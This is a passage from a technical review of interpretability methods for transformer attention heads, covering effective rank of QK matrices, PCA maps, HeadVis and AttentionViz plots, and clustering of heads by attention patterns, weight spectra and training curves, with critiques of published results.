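| Standard | 95.4% | 82.4% | 98.9% | 94.0% |
| Low-rank, rank 64 | 96.2% | 83.0% | 98.3% | 93.5% |
| Low-rank, rank 16 | 88.8% | 81.5% | – | – |
| Grouped-query | 90.5% (estimate) | 79.6% (estimate) | 95.4% | 91.7% |
| Multi-latent | 83.9% | 78.5% | 92.7% | 91.6% |
| Multi-query | 72.6% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 91.0% |

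O'Neill and colleagues did not measure the grouped-query values for 6 heads but estimated them from the larger model.

They also counted how many components it takes to explain 90% of the variance. With 18 heads, standard and low-rank attention needed about 16 or 17, grouped-query attention 15 or 16, and multi-query and multi-latent attention 14 or 15. With 6 heads, standard attention and the rank-64 design needed about 5, and multi-query attention 4 or 5.

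O'Neill and colleagues conclude that their design preserves nearly all the diversity of standard attention. They also point out that centring raises the effective rank of multi-query attention but lowers it for every other design. With 18 heads, multi-query attention is 12.7 points below standard attention before centring and 3.0 points below afterwards. In their explanation, sharing keys gives the QK matrices a strong common component, and the heads compensate with queries that vary more around it.

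### The ceiling on centred effective rank

The paper gives the number of heads as the maximum for the centred percentages, but centring removes one dimension, so the true maximum is 5/6 = 83.3% for 6 heads and 17/18 = 94.4% for 18. Standard attention almost reaches these limits, at 82.4% and 94.0%. Dividing each centred value by its maximum makes it comparable with the uncentred one. We calculated the rescaled values below from the published table; O'Neill and colleagues do not report them.

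| Design | 6 heads, rescaled | Rise in points | 18 heads, rescaled | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.9% | 3.5 | 99.5% | 0.6 |
| Low-rank, rank 64 | 99.6% | 3.4 | 99.0% | 0.7 |
| Low-rank, rank 16 | 97.8% | 9.0 | – | – |
| Grouped-query | – | – | 97.1% | 1.7 |
| Multi-latent | 94.2% | 10.3 | 97.0% | 4.3 |
| Multi-query | 94.1% | 21.5 | 96.4% | 10.2 |

Every design now rises after centring. Multi-query attention still rises the most, so it has a stronger common component, but it follows the general pattern.

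The ceiling also undermines a conclusion about model size. For the low-rank design, the gap between the uncentred and centred values shrinks from 13.2 points with 6 heads to 4.8 with 18. O'Neill and colleagues interpret this as a change in how larger models organize their heads, but the ceiling alone would produce gaps of 16.7 and 5.6 points if the heads were completely unrelated.

The component counts are also near their maximums. If all components had equal variance, reaching 90% of the variance would take 16 out of 17 components, or all 5 out of 5. The paper also reports that the first component holds only 15% to 20% of the variance. That can't be right for standard attention with 18 heads, because an effective rank of 94.0% limits any single component to about 8%.

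### Do queries compensate for shared keys?

When all heads share the key weights $W_K$, the average of their QK matrices is

$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_a W_{Q,a}^\top W_K = \overline{W}_Q^\top\, W_K$$

where $\overline{W}_Q$ is the average of the heads' query weights. If the query weights average to zero, so do the QK matrices. Shared keys therefore can't produce a strong common component by themselves; the query weights must have something in common as well.

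Random weights show the same thing. The residual stream of the 2.5-billion-parameter model has 2,304 dimensions, so if two heads share keys but have independent random queries, the cosine between their QK matrices has a standard deviation of only about 0.002. An untrained multi-query layer should therefore have nearly the maximum effective rank, both before and after centring. If every pair of heads were equally similar, the trained model's uncentred value of 86.2% would correspond to a cosine of about 0.17, compared with about 0.04 for standard attention. This suggests that training made the queries of multi-query heads more alike. The heatmaps for grouped-query attention also show higher similarity among heads that share keys.

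The centred effective rank can't show that heads are diverse either, because it ignores how much variance centring removes. Suppose every pair among 18 heads has a cosine similarity of 0.9. The 17 components left after centring have equal variance, so the centred effective rank is 17, the maximum, even though the heads are near-copies and the uncentred effective rank is only 1.8.

The results support the narrower claim that, beyond their common component, the QK matrices of multi-query heads vary in nearly as many directions as those of standard heads. Showing compensation would require following the query weights during training and comparing them with a baseline, but O'Neill and colleagues analysed only the final models, which they list as a limitation.

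### Large matrices are nearly orthogonal by default

A high effective rank is also weak evidence of specialization, because large matrices are nearly orthogonal unless something aligns them. For two unrelated heads with separate keys in the 2.5-billion-parameter model, the cosine between QK matrices has a standard deviation of 1/2304, or about 0.0004. If all 18 heads had pairwise cosines of 0.05, more than 100 times that standard deviation, the uncentred effective rank would still be about 98% of the maximum. A few closely related heads could be important to the model and barely change the effective rank.

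The QK matrix also leaves out the effects of rotary embeddings and normalization. For rotary models, an analyst could sum the dot products at several distances between tokens before centring. The matrix omits the values too, although multi-query heads also share those. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that the measure shows how diverse the weights allow the heads to be, not how differently the heads behave on real text.

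The ranking by diversity also differs from the ranking by performance. With 6 heads, multi-latent attention had nearly the lowest centred effective rank, 78.5%, but it predicted text slightly better than standard attention (0.876 bits per byte against 0.878, where lower is better). O'Neill and colleagues conclude that a model's capacity matters more for quality than these geometric properties.

### How to read a map of heads

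The share of variance that a PCA map explains is meaningful only relative to a baseline. For $H$ unrelated heads with vectors of equal length, each component explains $1/(H-1)$ of the variance. Two components therefore explain 18% for the 12 heads in one GPT-2 small layer, but 1.4% for all 144 heads. Shuffling each head's tokens separately gives a better baseline for real activations.

The share also depends on the centring. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a small language model with two layers of eight heads. They measured each head's susceptibility to individual tokens, meaning how the loss associated with varying that head's weights responds when the training data shift slightly towards a token. For each layer, they subtracted each head's mean over tokens and standardized the result, then ran PCA without subtracting the average head.

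The first component was a response that all heads shared, and it accounted for 95.34% of the variance in the first layer and 99.14% in the second. The second component accounted for only 1.83% and 0.39%, but it separated the heads of the induction circuit from the rest. These heads continue repeated sequences. Some attend to the previous token, and later ones use that information to find what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Subtracting the average head would remove most of the shared response and raise the second component's share in the first layer to about 39%, but it would hardly change that component's pattern across heads.

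A component that explains little variance can therefore still be worth examining. In the same study, the third component explained 0.73% and 0.11% of the variance, and earlier ablations had linked three of its five positively loaded heads to bracket matching. The order of components can also change. When Baker and colleagues ran PCA on average susceptibilities recorded throughout training, the induction heads loaded most strongly on the third component instead of the second.

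Heads that look close on a two-dimensional map may be far apart in the dimensions it leaves out. If 18 heads are unrelated, every pair is equally far apart, but the first two components show on average only 2/17, or 12%, of each head's squared distance from the centre. Some heads may then appear to cluster in the middle. It helps to calculate this percentage for every head and to check apparent neighbours in the original table of similarities.

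A single head can also determine an axis. Suppose 12 heads have outputs at right angles to each other, 11 of them with length 1 and one with length 10. The first component accounts for 90% of the variance, but it only separates the long output from the other 11, which all have the same coordinate on it. Scaling every vector to length 1 fixes this case, but a head with an unusual direction can still dominate, as C does in the three-head example. Repeating the PCA without the outlier shows how the other heads differ.

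Differences in depth or vector length can look like differences in function. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) studied the same two-layer model and found that the second component depended on scaling. It mostly separated the first layer from the second until each head was standardized, after which it clearly separated the induction circuit from the other heads. In the map by Bali and colleagues, the heads also fell in order of depth. Running PCA within one layer, or subtracting each layer's average head, removes the main effect of depth. Colouring the points by layer and then by vector length shows whether either one explains the axes.

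Wang and Murfet also tested whether the second component was related to how the circuit forms. They retrained the model with different weights on the tokens at the component's negative end, which were mostly repeats of earlier sequences. Ignoring these tokens almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Counting them four times made the heads form earlier and often produced three, compared with one or sometimes two in the unmodified models. This is good evidence that the component tracks induction, but it doesn't show that any two heads close together on it do the same job.

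Finally, a map should stay much the same when the data change. Baker and colleagues repeated their PCA on 10 independent samples, each with 20,000 tokens from every dataset, and the loadings varied little. The second component also identified the induction circuit in all four models they trained from different random starting weights. A map built from weights alone doesn't depend on a text sample, but retraining the model can still change it.

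An analyst can test how much the map depends on particular heads by leaving out one head at a time. Sampling heads with replacement, as in a standard bootstrap, would create duplicates that look like perfect clusters. Before comparing two maps, the analyst should rotate or reflect one to match the other, because the signs of components are arbitrary and components with similar eigenvalues can mix. For example, if the second and third eigenvalues are nearly equal, a slightly different text can produce a different second axis even though the heads have barely moved in the plane of those two components.

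## PCA of the queries, keys and outputs inside one head

PCA can also help show whether a single head does one thing or several. In this case, each point is a pair of tokens, one attending to the other, and the analyst looks for groups among the pairs.

### How HeadVis builds its plots

HeadVis, the Anthropic tool that Luger and colleagues released in May 2026, computes these plots for every head in advance. When token $i$ attends to token $j$, the head adds

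$$o_{ij} = A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

to the residual stream of token $i$. Summing this over all attended tokens gives the head output $h_i$. HeadVis finds the token pairs for which $o_{ij}$ is longest, collects the query $q_i$, the key $k_j$ and the output $o_{ij}$ of each pair, and runs PCA separately on the three sets.

Rules about tokens, not the PCA, determine the colour of each point. For example, one rule labels a pair as a year if the attended token is "1", the attending token is a three-digit number and the two are adjacent. So if the colours match the clusters, the clustering itself did not produce the match.

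HeadVis leaves out the values because $o_{ij}$ is the value $v_j$ multiplied by a fixed matrix and the attention weight, so Luger and colleagues expect plots of values and outputs to look much the same. Outputs are also the safer choice because they don't depend on the head's internal coordinates. The plots can still differ. If a head moves the same value with weights of 0.3 and 0.9, the two pairs coincide in a plot of values, but in a plot of outputs one lies three times as far from the origin as the other. The output weights can also stretch some directions more than others.

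### A head with three behaviours

Luger and colleagues applied the tool to Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic language model. One of their heads comes from research on line breaks. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how the same model breaks lines in text of fixed width. An early-layer head helps it measure the current line by attending from one newline to a previous one. On ordinary text, Luger and colleagues found that this line-width head also does two other things:

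| Behaviour | Attending token | Attended token |
|---|---|---|
| Newlines | A newline | A previous newline |
| Years from 1000 to 1999 | "776" in 1776 | "1" |
| Words of several tokens | "ability" in "interpretability" | "interpret" |

The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the first few components of all three PCAs and accounted for most of the examples that Luger and colleagues looked at. The researchers are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic, meaning that it carries out several unrelated behaviours.

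The clean clusters in the PCA support this conclusion less than they appear to. In every year pair the attended token is "1", and in every newline pair both tokens are newlines. In an early layer, a token's vector probably still depends mostly on the token itself, so even a random projection might separate these groups. This applies to the outputs as well as the keys because, apart from the attention weight, the outputs depend only on the attended token. The plots do rule out that the head maps these different tokens to the same place, which was the reason for the check. Comparing the plots with those from a random projection of the same width would show how much of the separation comes from the head.

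Luger and colleagues propose a more direct test but haven't done it. They would find weights for three separate heads, each with one of the behaviours, and show that the heads together reproduce the original output.

The clusters also don't show exactly which inputs trigger a behaviour. To study the years more closely, Luger and colleagues split the attention score into contributions from pairs of features. Features are directions in the model's activity that a separately trained network has linked to recognizable concepts. A feature for "1" interacted with features for the three digits that followed, which suggested that the behaviour covered every year from 1000 to 1999. But when they varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a cut-off that neither the attention patterns nor the features had shown.

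A head can have several behaviours that later layers can still distinguish. In GPT-2 small, for example, a head can write in up to 64 independent directions, so it could use different directions for years and newlines. A single neuron writes in only one direction, so if it responds to two unrelated things, later layers need other neurons to distinguish which one occurred, an arrangement that researchers call superposition. Luger and colleagues don't know whether the line-width head relies on other heads in this way.

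### One cloud and one broad function

The second case is a middle-layer head that earlier work had linked to finding the correct answer in multiple-choice questions. None of the examples that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions. Its attention patterns were hard to interpret, and its queries, keys and outputs each formed one continuous cloud.

Luger and colleagues therefore turned to features again. In every example they examined, the head copied content from the attended token. It attended to that token because a key feature for content marked as relevant matched a query feature for being about to produce such content. This happened in multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and a dialogue between two speakers, with different features each time.

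To see whether these were one behaviour or many, they passed the feature for "correct answer" through the head's key weights and looked for other features that then pointed the same way. The closest ones were also about relevant content, in a wider range of contexts. These features were nearly at right angles to each other in the residual stream, so the key weights had brought them together. The same kind of analysis of the line-width head's years behaviour found only features about years.

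The closest features share a meaning, which supports the idea that the head has a single broad function. Their cosines alone would be weak evidence, because the features came from a dictionary of 10 million. If the head had a width of 128, the closest of 10 million random directions would have a cosine of about 0.44 with any given direction. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one behaviour, but they studied only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on the rest.

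Whether a head has several functions also depends on how we count them. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models* (2025) calls a head polysemantic if disabling it changes, by more than a set threshold, how the model distinguishes more than one visual feature, such as colour and shape. By a similar rule, the answer-selection head could count as polysemantic because it helps with several tasks, even if it does the same thing in each. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, points out that disabling a head with several functions disrupts all of them at once, which shows that the head matters but not what it does.

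### A head that attends to the odd one out

In the third case, the useful geometry came from cosines between queries and keys. This head, also in a middle layer, attends mostly between places, people and sports teams, but the pairings are not the obvious ones. It attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd, but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for. In a test sentence, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did.

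Luger and colleagues then wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities and claimed they were all in one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. If all five cities were equally likely to get the most attention, this would happen 20% of the time.

They also looked for this rule in the head's vectors. They took the query for each country from a short phrase, did the same for the key of each city, and subtracted the mean across countries from the queries and the mean across cities from the keys. These were the average cosines:

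| Comparison | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Country query and keys of its own cities | −0.47 |
| Country query and keys of other cities | +0.01 |
| Country and its own cities in the residual stream | +0.17 |

A country and its cities start out slightly similar, and the head's weights turn this into a strong opposition. If four of the country's cities each have a score of −3 and a foreign city has a score of 0, the softmax gives the foreign city 83% of the attention among the five.

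The opposition is more robust than the exact value of −0.47. Changing the head's internal coordinates can affect the size of a cosine but not its sign, because every dot product stays the same, even after the means are subtracted.

The rule explains only part of what the head does. Many of the examples from ordinary text don't clearly fit it, and some aren't about places at all. One of these examples turned out to follow the rule after all. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated word, "a", with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had written Zambian features into the vector for "a", so the head was attending from one country to features of another. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the weight to 0.08, and replacing it with Lusaka, Zambia's capital, reduced it to 0.10. With the other 51 African countries, the median weight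 was 0.27. A token can therefore be a poor guide to what its key contains, which is a problem for any plot that colours points by token.

### How the plots can mislead

Clusters can lie in directions that don't affect attention, as Luger and colleagues acknowledge. For instance, if all of a head's queries lie along the first coordinate axis, keys near (1, 10) and keys near (1, −10) form two clear clusters but get nearly the same attention scores.

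We can reduce this problem by using the distance between keys that Yao and colleagues proposed, which means multiplying each key by the square root of the matrix $\mathbb{E}[q q^\top]$ before running PCA. The two clusters in the example then merge, and changes in the head's internal coordinates no longer affect the distances in the plot.

Real groups can also be missing from the plot. Suppose two groups of keys lie at −1 and +1 on one coordinate, with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each group. They are ten standard deviations apart, but the coordinate's total variance is only 1.04. If two other coordinates each have a variance of 4, the first two components will lie along those coordinates, and the groups will overlap completely in the plot. Several groups may also need more than two components. For example, ten equally distant groups need nine.

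HeadVis keeps only the token pairs with the longest outputs, which leaves out behaviours that produce small outputs and can create clusters where none exist. Suppose a head writes along a single direction, with a strength that varies smoothly from −1 to 1. If we keep only outputs longer than 0.8, the middle of the range disappears and two clusters remain. Plotting a random sample of pairs alongside the strongest ones would show whether the gap is real.

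If the analyst already has a variable in mind, contrastive covariances are an alternative to PCA. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) computes the covariance between queries and keys twice, once for pairs in which the variable matches and once for pairs in which it doesn't, while holding other variables constant. A singular value decomposition of the difference then gives the query and key directions that represent the variable, and how many there are. Unlike ordinary PCA, the method ignores variation that appears only in the queries or only in the keys, but it can't discover a variable that nobody thought to test.

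### Queries and keys in one plot

HeadVis plots queries and keys separately. In 2023, Yeh and colleagues had put both in the same plot with AttentionViz, so that a query would lie close to the keys it attends to. This works only if distance reflects the dot product. The squared distance between a query and a key is

$$\|q - k\|^2 = \|q\|^2 + \|k\|^2 - 2\, q \cdot k$$

In real heads, queries and keys vary in length, so the key closest to a query may not have the highest score. It always would if all the lengths were equal. The queries and keys also often form two separate clouds.

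AttentionViz corrects for this in two ways, neither of which affects attention. It adds the same vector to every key so that the query and key clouds have the same centre. This shifts all of a query's scores by the same amount, which the softmax cancels. It also multiplies every query by a number $c$ and divides every key by $c$, which leaves the dot products unchanged.

The second correction can make a large difference. Suppose queries have length 1 and keys have lengths between 8 and 10. Then $\|k\|^2$ ranges from 64 to 100, a spread of 36. For a key of length 9, the term $2\, q \cdot k$ ranges from −18 to 18, also a spread of 36. A key's length therefore affects its distance about as much as its direction does. With $c = 3$, queries have length 3 and keys have lengths between 2.7 and 3.3. The spread from key length falls to 4, while the spread from the dot product is still 36.

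AttentionViz chooses $c$ separately for each head so that distance tracks the dot product as closely as possible, especially for nearby pairs. The average rank correlation between cosine distance and dot product was −0.938 in BERT and −0.792 in GPT-2, where −1 would be perfect. The two measures differ only in that the dot product depends on vector length, so these correlations mainly show how little the remaining differences in length change the ranking, not how well a two-dimensional plot preserves the distances.

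Yeh and colleagues checked several observations from the plots against attention patterns. In BERT, the plots of some layer 3 heads showed spirals, with tokens arranged by their position in the sentence, and these heads attended to the next token. In a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, one head arranged black-and-white patches by brightness and another arranged coloured patches by hue.

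Another head in the vision transformer attended from each patch to itself. Its query and key weights had a correlation of 0.94, and Yeh and colleagues describe the two projections as redundant. But similar weights are also a simple way to produce this behaviour. If every token's query equals its key and all the vectors have the same length, each token's best match is itself. The head still needs both sets of weights, even though they duplicate each other.

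Yeh and colleagues also found that queries in GPT-2 were on average 4.59 shorter than keys, whereas in BERT they were 0.41 longer. None of the experts they interviewed could explain the gap in GPT-2. Since $c$ can change the gap without affecting attention, the gap alone isn't evidence that the heads behave unusually.

One expert asked how they could know whether to trust the plots, a concern mainly about t-SNE and UMAP, which AttentionViz offers besides PCA. Both are designed to keep neighbouring points together but can distort larger distances, so gaps between clusters may mean little. PCA doesn't distort distances in this way. AttentionViz also leaves out the values, so its plots show where a head attends but not what it copies.

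### Similar outputs in BERT

*Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* compared each BERT head's output vectors at different tokens, before the output weights are applied. For texts of 128 tokens, it calculated the dot product of the vectors for every pair of tokens, which gives a 128 by 128 table for each head. After centring, the same table could be used for a PCA with one point per token.

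In the last layer, one head gave similar outputs to copies of the same word throughout a text, while the other heads mostly linked tokens closer together. The study also found that most of a head's strongest pairs included one particular token, which usually differed from head to head. It concludes that heads specialize in different tokens.

Using dot products weakens this conclusion, because long vectors have large dot products with almost every other vector. Suppose one token has an output of length 10 and the others have length 1. A cosine of 0.3 with the long vector gives a dot product of 3, while the dot product of two short vectors can't exceed 1, even if they are identical. The long vector will then appear in all the strongest pairs, whatever the head does. Using cosines as well would show whether the result depends on vector length.

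The study also reports that more than 33% of strong pairs were within one sentence, and attributes this to training because each text had three or four sentences. But unequal sentence lengths raise the share expected by chance. With sentences of 60, 40 and 28 tokens, about 37% of random pairs fall within the same sentence. Only the excess over such a baseline would be evidence of a preference for same-sentence pairs.

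The study didn't disable heads or change their outputs, so its claim of specialization describes the geometry of the outputs, not what the heads do for the model. The head that links repeated words is the most convincing case of specialization, because the other heads processed the same texts without showing the same pattern.

### Specialized heads in vision transformers

Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, made a similar claim about vision transformers and partly tested it. They ran PCA on each head's outputs for 80,000 images, using one output per image, taken at a special token that represents the whole image.

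The first component explained about 50% of a head's variance in the first layers but only about 10% in the last layers. A plot of the first two components therefore leaves out much more in late layers. In OpenCLIP-L, a model trained to match images with text, the number of components needed to explain 99% of the variance rose from 33 in the first layer to 60 in the last. A nearest-neighbour method, which can follow curved shapes, estimated about 20 dimensions in both layers.

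The gap between the two estimates suggests that outputs in late layers lie on curved surfaces. Points on a circle, for example, differ only in their angle, but PCA needs two components to describe them. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku also represents the number of characters in a line along a curve. A PCA plot without clusters may therefore still have structure, such as a continuous quantity that the head represents.

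#### Does the first component show what a head does?

Basile and colleagues then examined what the components mean in the last four layers of OpenCLIP-L. One algorithm chose five text descriptions that fit a head's whole output, and another chose five that fit only its first component. For one head, both algorithms chose descriptions of photos of letters, and the agreement was almost five standard deviations from the average. For a head associated with scenery, the agreement was no better than average.

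Only 14 of the 64 heads had an agreement score above 2, so the first component summarizes some heads well, but not most. Basile and colleagues also report the absolute value of the score, so a high value could in principle mean unusually poor agreement. Even for the letters head, the result depended on the choice of tokens. With the tokens for individual image patches, the first component matched descriptions of patterns, and letters appeared only in the second.

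#### Keeping a few heads

To test whether some heads carry the information needed for a task, Basile and colleagues kept the outputs of only 5% of the heads, about 19 of the 384 in OpenCLIP-L, and removed everything else from the final sum. These are the average accuracies on ten image classification datasets:

| What remained in the final sum | BLIP-L | OpenCLIP-L |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 59% | 70% |
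| All heads and nothing else | 53% | 62% |
| 5% of heads, chosen by accuracy on labelled images | 61% | 73% |
| 5% of heads, chosen by correlation with the model's output | 58% | 71% |
| 5% of heads, chosen at random | 28% | 33% |

A few well-chosen heads did about as well as the whole model, and much better on some datasets. On handwritten digits, OpenCLIP-L improved from 54% to 85%. But the test removed heads only from the final sum. The remaining heads still received everything the others had passed on through earlier layers, so the result doesn't show that the model could work with only 19 heads.

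Random heads are also a weak comparison, because many come from early layers and may contribute little directly to the final output. Random heads from the last few layers would be a fairer baseline.

The overlap between the chosen heads is better evidence of specialization. For two datasets of satellite and aerial images, 81% of the heads chosen for either dataset were chosen for both. For satellite images and handwritten digits, the figure was 3%. Using the heads chosen for one dataset on another would test whether they are useful for one kind of image or for images in general.

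Basile and colleagues also tested the components with ResiDual, a method that learns how much to strengthen or weaken each component of each head for a given task. ResiDual raised the average accuracy of OpenCLIP-L from 70% to 91%. A learned linear transformation of the model's output reached the same accuracy with about 45 times as many parameters. The improvement shows that the components are useful directions to adjust, but the paper doesn't compare them with random directions in the same heads.

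Another approach is to find the important heads first and then apply PCA. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) injected a signal at different positions in a text and used patching, which replaces a head's activity with activity from another run, to find the heads that pass on the signal's position. It then ran a three-dimensional PCA on the outputs of every head in one layer each of Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The outputs of the heads found by patching formed separate clusters for different positions, while the other heads' outputs formed a single mixed cloud. Patching provides the evidence that the heads matter, and PCA shows what information their outputs contain.

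## Clustering heads and finding specialized and anomalous ones

The distances used to map heads can also sort them into groups and identify heads that fit no group. Clustering algorithms return groups even when the data contains none, so checking the groups matters more than choosing the algorithm.

### Distance, method and number of groups

Take the two heads from the earlier example, which each give 90% of their attention to the first token and 10% to a token of their own. Their rows have a cosine of 0.988, so they look almost identical. The Jensen–Shannon divergence instead compares each row with the average of the two:

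$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_j P_j \log_2 \frac{P_j}{M_j} + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_j Q_j \log_2 \frac{Q_j}{M_j}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

Total variation distance ranges from 0 for identical attention rows to 1 for rows with no token in common. For these two heads it is 0.1, the share of attention on which they differ. Their cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) is only 0.012, so the two measures could lead to different clusters.

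The most common clustering method, k-means, needs a feature vector for each head. It starts with $k$ centres, assigns each head to the nearest one, and moves each centre to the average of its heads. It repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. The result can depend on the starting centres, so it is worth running k-means several times. K-means uses straight-line distance, but if every vector has length 1, the squared distance between two vectors is $2(1 - \cos)$, so a smaller distance means a higher cosine similarity.

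Hierarchical clustering needs only a table of distances, so it also works with measures like the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It starts with every head in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. The result depends on how we define the distance between groups. Suppose heads A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.9, as do B and C, but A and C have a similarity of only 0.62. If we merge groups whenever their closest members have a similarity above 0.85, all three heads end up together. If we require every pair in a group to exceed 0.85, A and C end up in different groups.

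The analyst also has to choose the number of groups. A common guide is the silhouette score, which compares a head's average distance to its own group, $a$, with its average distance to the nearest other group, $b$:

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

A silhouette score near 1 means that the head is much closer to its own group than to any other. But data without distinct groups can also score well. If heads are spread evenly along a line and k-means cuts the line in half, the average silhouette score is 0.63, and the two groups account for 75% of the variance.

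### Checking the clusters

Resampling tests whether the clusters depend on a particular text sample. The analyst clusters the heads again using half of the text and counts how many stay grouped with the same heads. Stability is necessary but doesn't prove the groups are real. In the example of the line, a new sample would produce nearly the same cut in the middle, and only heads near the cut would change groups.

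Shuffled data provide a better test of whether the heads form groups at all. Shuffling each feature's values separately across heads preserves that feature's spread but destroys the combinations of features that define a cluster. If the shuffled data have nearly the same silhouette score as the original data, the original clusters are probably an artifact of the clustering algorithm.

The third check compares the clusters with layer labels, because grouping by depth can be mistaken for grouping by function, as it can on a PCA map. Subtracting each layer's average feature vector from the vectors of its heads and clustering again shows which groups remain.

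It is best to name a cluster only after these checks, using text left out of the clustering. The analyst can describe what the heads seem to do, turn the description into a rule and test the rule on new text. Otherwise the name may just restate the features used for clustering.

### Clusters of attention patterns in BERT

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) calculated the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between every pair of heads in BERT. They placed the heads on a plane so that the distances between points matched the divergences as closely as possible. Heads in the same layer were often close together. The paper suggests that randomly setting some attention weights to zero during training may have encouraged this apparent redundancy.

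Guan, Leng and colleagues clustered the 384 heads of BERT-large with k-means in *How Far Does BERT Look At* (2020). They described each head by 21 numbers, averaged over 1,000 samples from a question-answering dataset. One was each token's attention to itself. Four were the attention to commas, full stops and two marker tokens that BERT adds to its input. The other 16 were the attention to tokens in equal windows at increasing distances.

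These features are coarse. In a text of 320 tokens, each window covers 20 tokens. The windows also don't distinguish between tokens before and after the current one, so a head that attends to the previous token gets the same features as one that attends to the next.

Guan and colleagues chose four groups because a t-SNE plot seemed to show four, and a second clustering method gave similar results. They named the groups after how their attention patterns look. Dense heads spread their attention widely, diagonal heads attend to nearby tokens, and vertical heads attend to the markers and punctuation. The fourth group combines the dense and vertical patterns.

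When Guan and colleagues repeated the clustering 10 times with random halves of the data, between 94% and 96% of heads stayed in the same group. But clustering into three or five groups was also stable, and they preferred four because people could interpret them. Depth also explains part of the result, since dense heads were mostly in the first layers, mixed heads in the middle and vertical heads in the higher layers. Only diagonal heads appeared at almost every depth.

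The strongest evidence that the groups matter comes from changing a whole group at once. The researchers removed the attention of every head in a group or replaced it with an even spread over all tokens, then measured accuracy on the question-answering task, where the unchanged model scored 82.85%.

| Group | Heads | Attention removed | Attention spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 100 | 79.92% | 74.68% |
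| Diagonal | 102 | 4.59% | 1.27% |
| Dense and vertical | 131 | 73.33% | 9.13% |
| Vertical | 51 | 81.42% | 53.17% |

(The number of heads comes from the published percentages. The paper gives 25.56% for diagonal heads, but the four shares then add up to only 98.99%, so 26.56% is probably correct.)

The dense and diagonal groups are almost the same size, so size can't explain why removing one lowers accuracy by 3 points and removing the other lowers it by 78. Another test showed that diagonal heads mostly carry information within sentences. Blocking their attention to other sentences left accuracy at 82.29%, but blocking their attention within sentences reduced it to 16.96%.

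Guan and colleagues conclude that the exact attention weights of dense heads hardly matter, because replacing them with an even spread lowers performance by less than 10 points. But removing these heads lowers it even less, so an even spread is not a good substitute. The difference is larger for vertical heads, where removal lowers performance by 1.4 points and an even spread lowers it by almost 30. One explanation is that these heads normally attend to tokens that add little to the output. Forcing them to attend everywhere would then add content that later layers don't normally receive.

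### Clusters of weight spectra

We can also cluster heads without any text by using the singular values of their QK matrices. We sort each head's singular values and divide them by their sum to get a feature vector that shows how evenly the head uses its directions. The singular values don't depend on the head's internal coordinates, and for a head of width 64, we can calculate them from a 64 by 64 matrix.

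Singular values measure the strength of directions but don't identify them. A head that attends to verbs and another that attends to punctuation can have the same singular values. Reversing the sign of $W_Q$ also leaves the singular values unchanged, even though it reverses the sign of every score. The clusters therefore group heads by how many directions they use, which is a weak basis for inferring what they do.

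Layer labels are an especially important check here. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that the size of the QK and OV matrices varies from layer to layer in GPT-2 small, so k-means could separate layers by size alone if the spectra aren't scaled first.

### Clusters of training curves

Another approach is to group heads by how they develop during training. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) studied a two-layer attention-only language model. At many points in training, they estimated how tightly the loss constrains each head's weights.

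The measure comes from a volume. Let $V(t)$ be the volume of settings of a head's weights, close to the trained ones, that change the loss by less than $t$. The learning coefficient describes how quickly this volume shrinks as the tolerance $t$ gets smaller:

$$\lambda = -\lim_{t \to 0} \log_2 \frac{V(t/2)}{V(t)}$$

Suppose a head has one weight $w$ and the loss rises by $w^2$ as the weight moves away from its trained value. The range in which the loss rises by at most $t$ is $2\sqrt{t}$ wide, so halving $t$ divides the range by $\sqrt{2}$, and $\lambda$ is 1/2. If the loss rises by $w^4$, $\lambda$ is 1/4. Adding a weight that doesn't affect the loss adds 0. A head with a high coefficient therefore has many directions in which moving its weights raises the loss.

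In theory, the coefficient doesn't depend on the head's internal coordinates, but estimates of it can. Researchers estimate it by sampling weights near the trained ones with a penalty on distance, and stretching the coordinates changes those distances.

#### What the curves revealed

The heads' curves were similar early in training but later diverged. Wang and colleagues applied k-means to the curves, and the clusters matched the types they had assigned from the heads' behaviour. They defined three types by what the heads do: previous-token heads, current-token heads and induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. They called all remaining heads "multigram heads" because removing them mainly harmed the prediction of common sequences of three or four tokens.

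The match is good evidence that heads with different behaviour develop differently, but it doesn't show that heads in one cluster do the same job. The multigram group is a leftover category, and one of its members specializes in matching brackets. Another member handled other sequences early in training and started handling brackets later.

The two induction heads also differed. Their coefficients were almost equal at the end of training, but one was clearly higher when Wang and colleagues measured the loss on computer code. The examples whose loss rose most when that head was removed contained more punctuation and special characters.

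#### Shape or height

K-means may have grouped the curves by shape or by height. Adding the same trend to every curve doesn't change the distances between them, so it can't affect the clusters. But if each head's curve were a shared curve multiplied by a different number, the curves would differ only in height, and k-means would group the heads by height.

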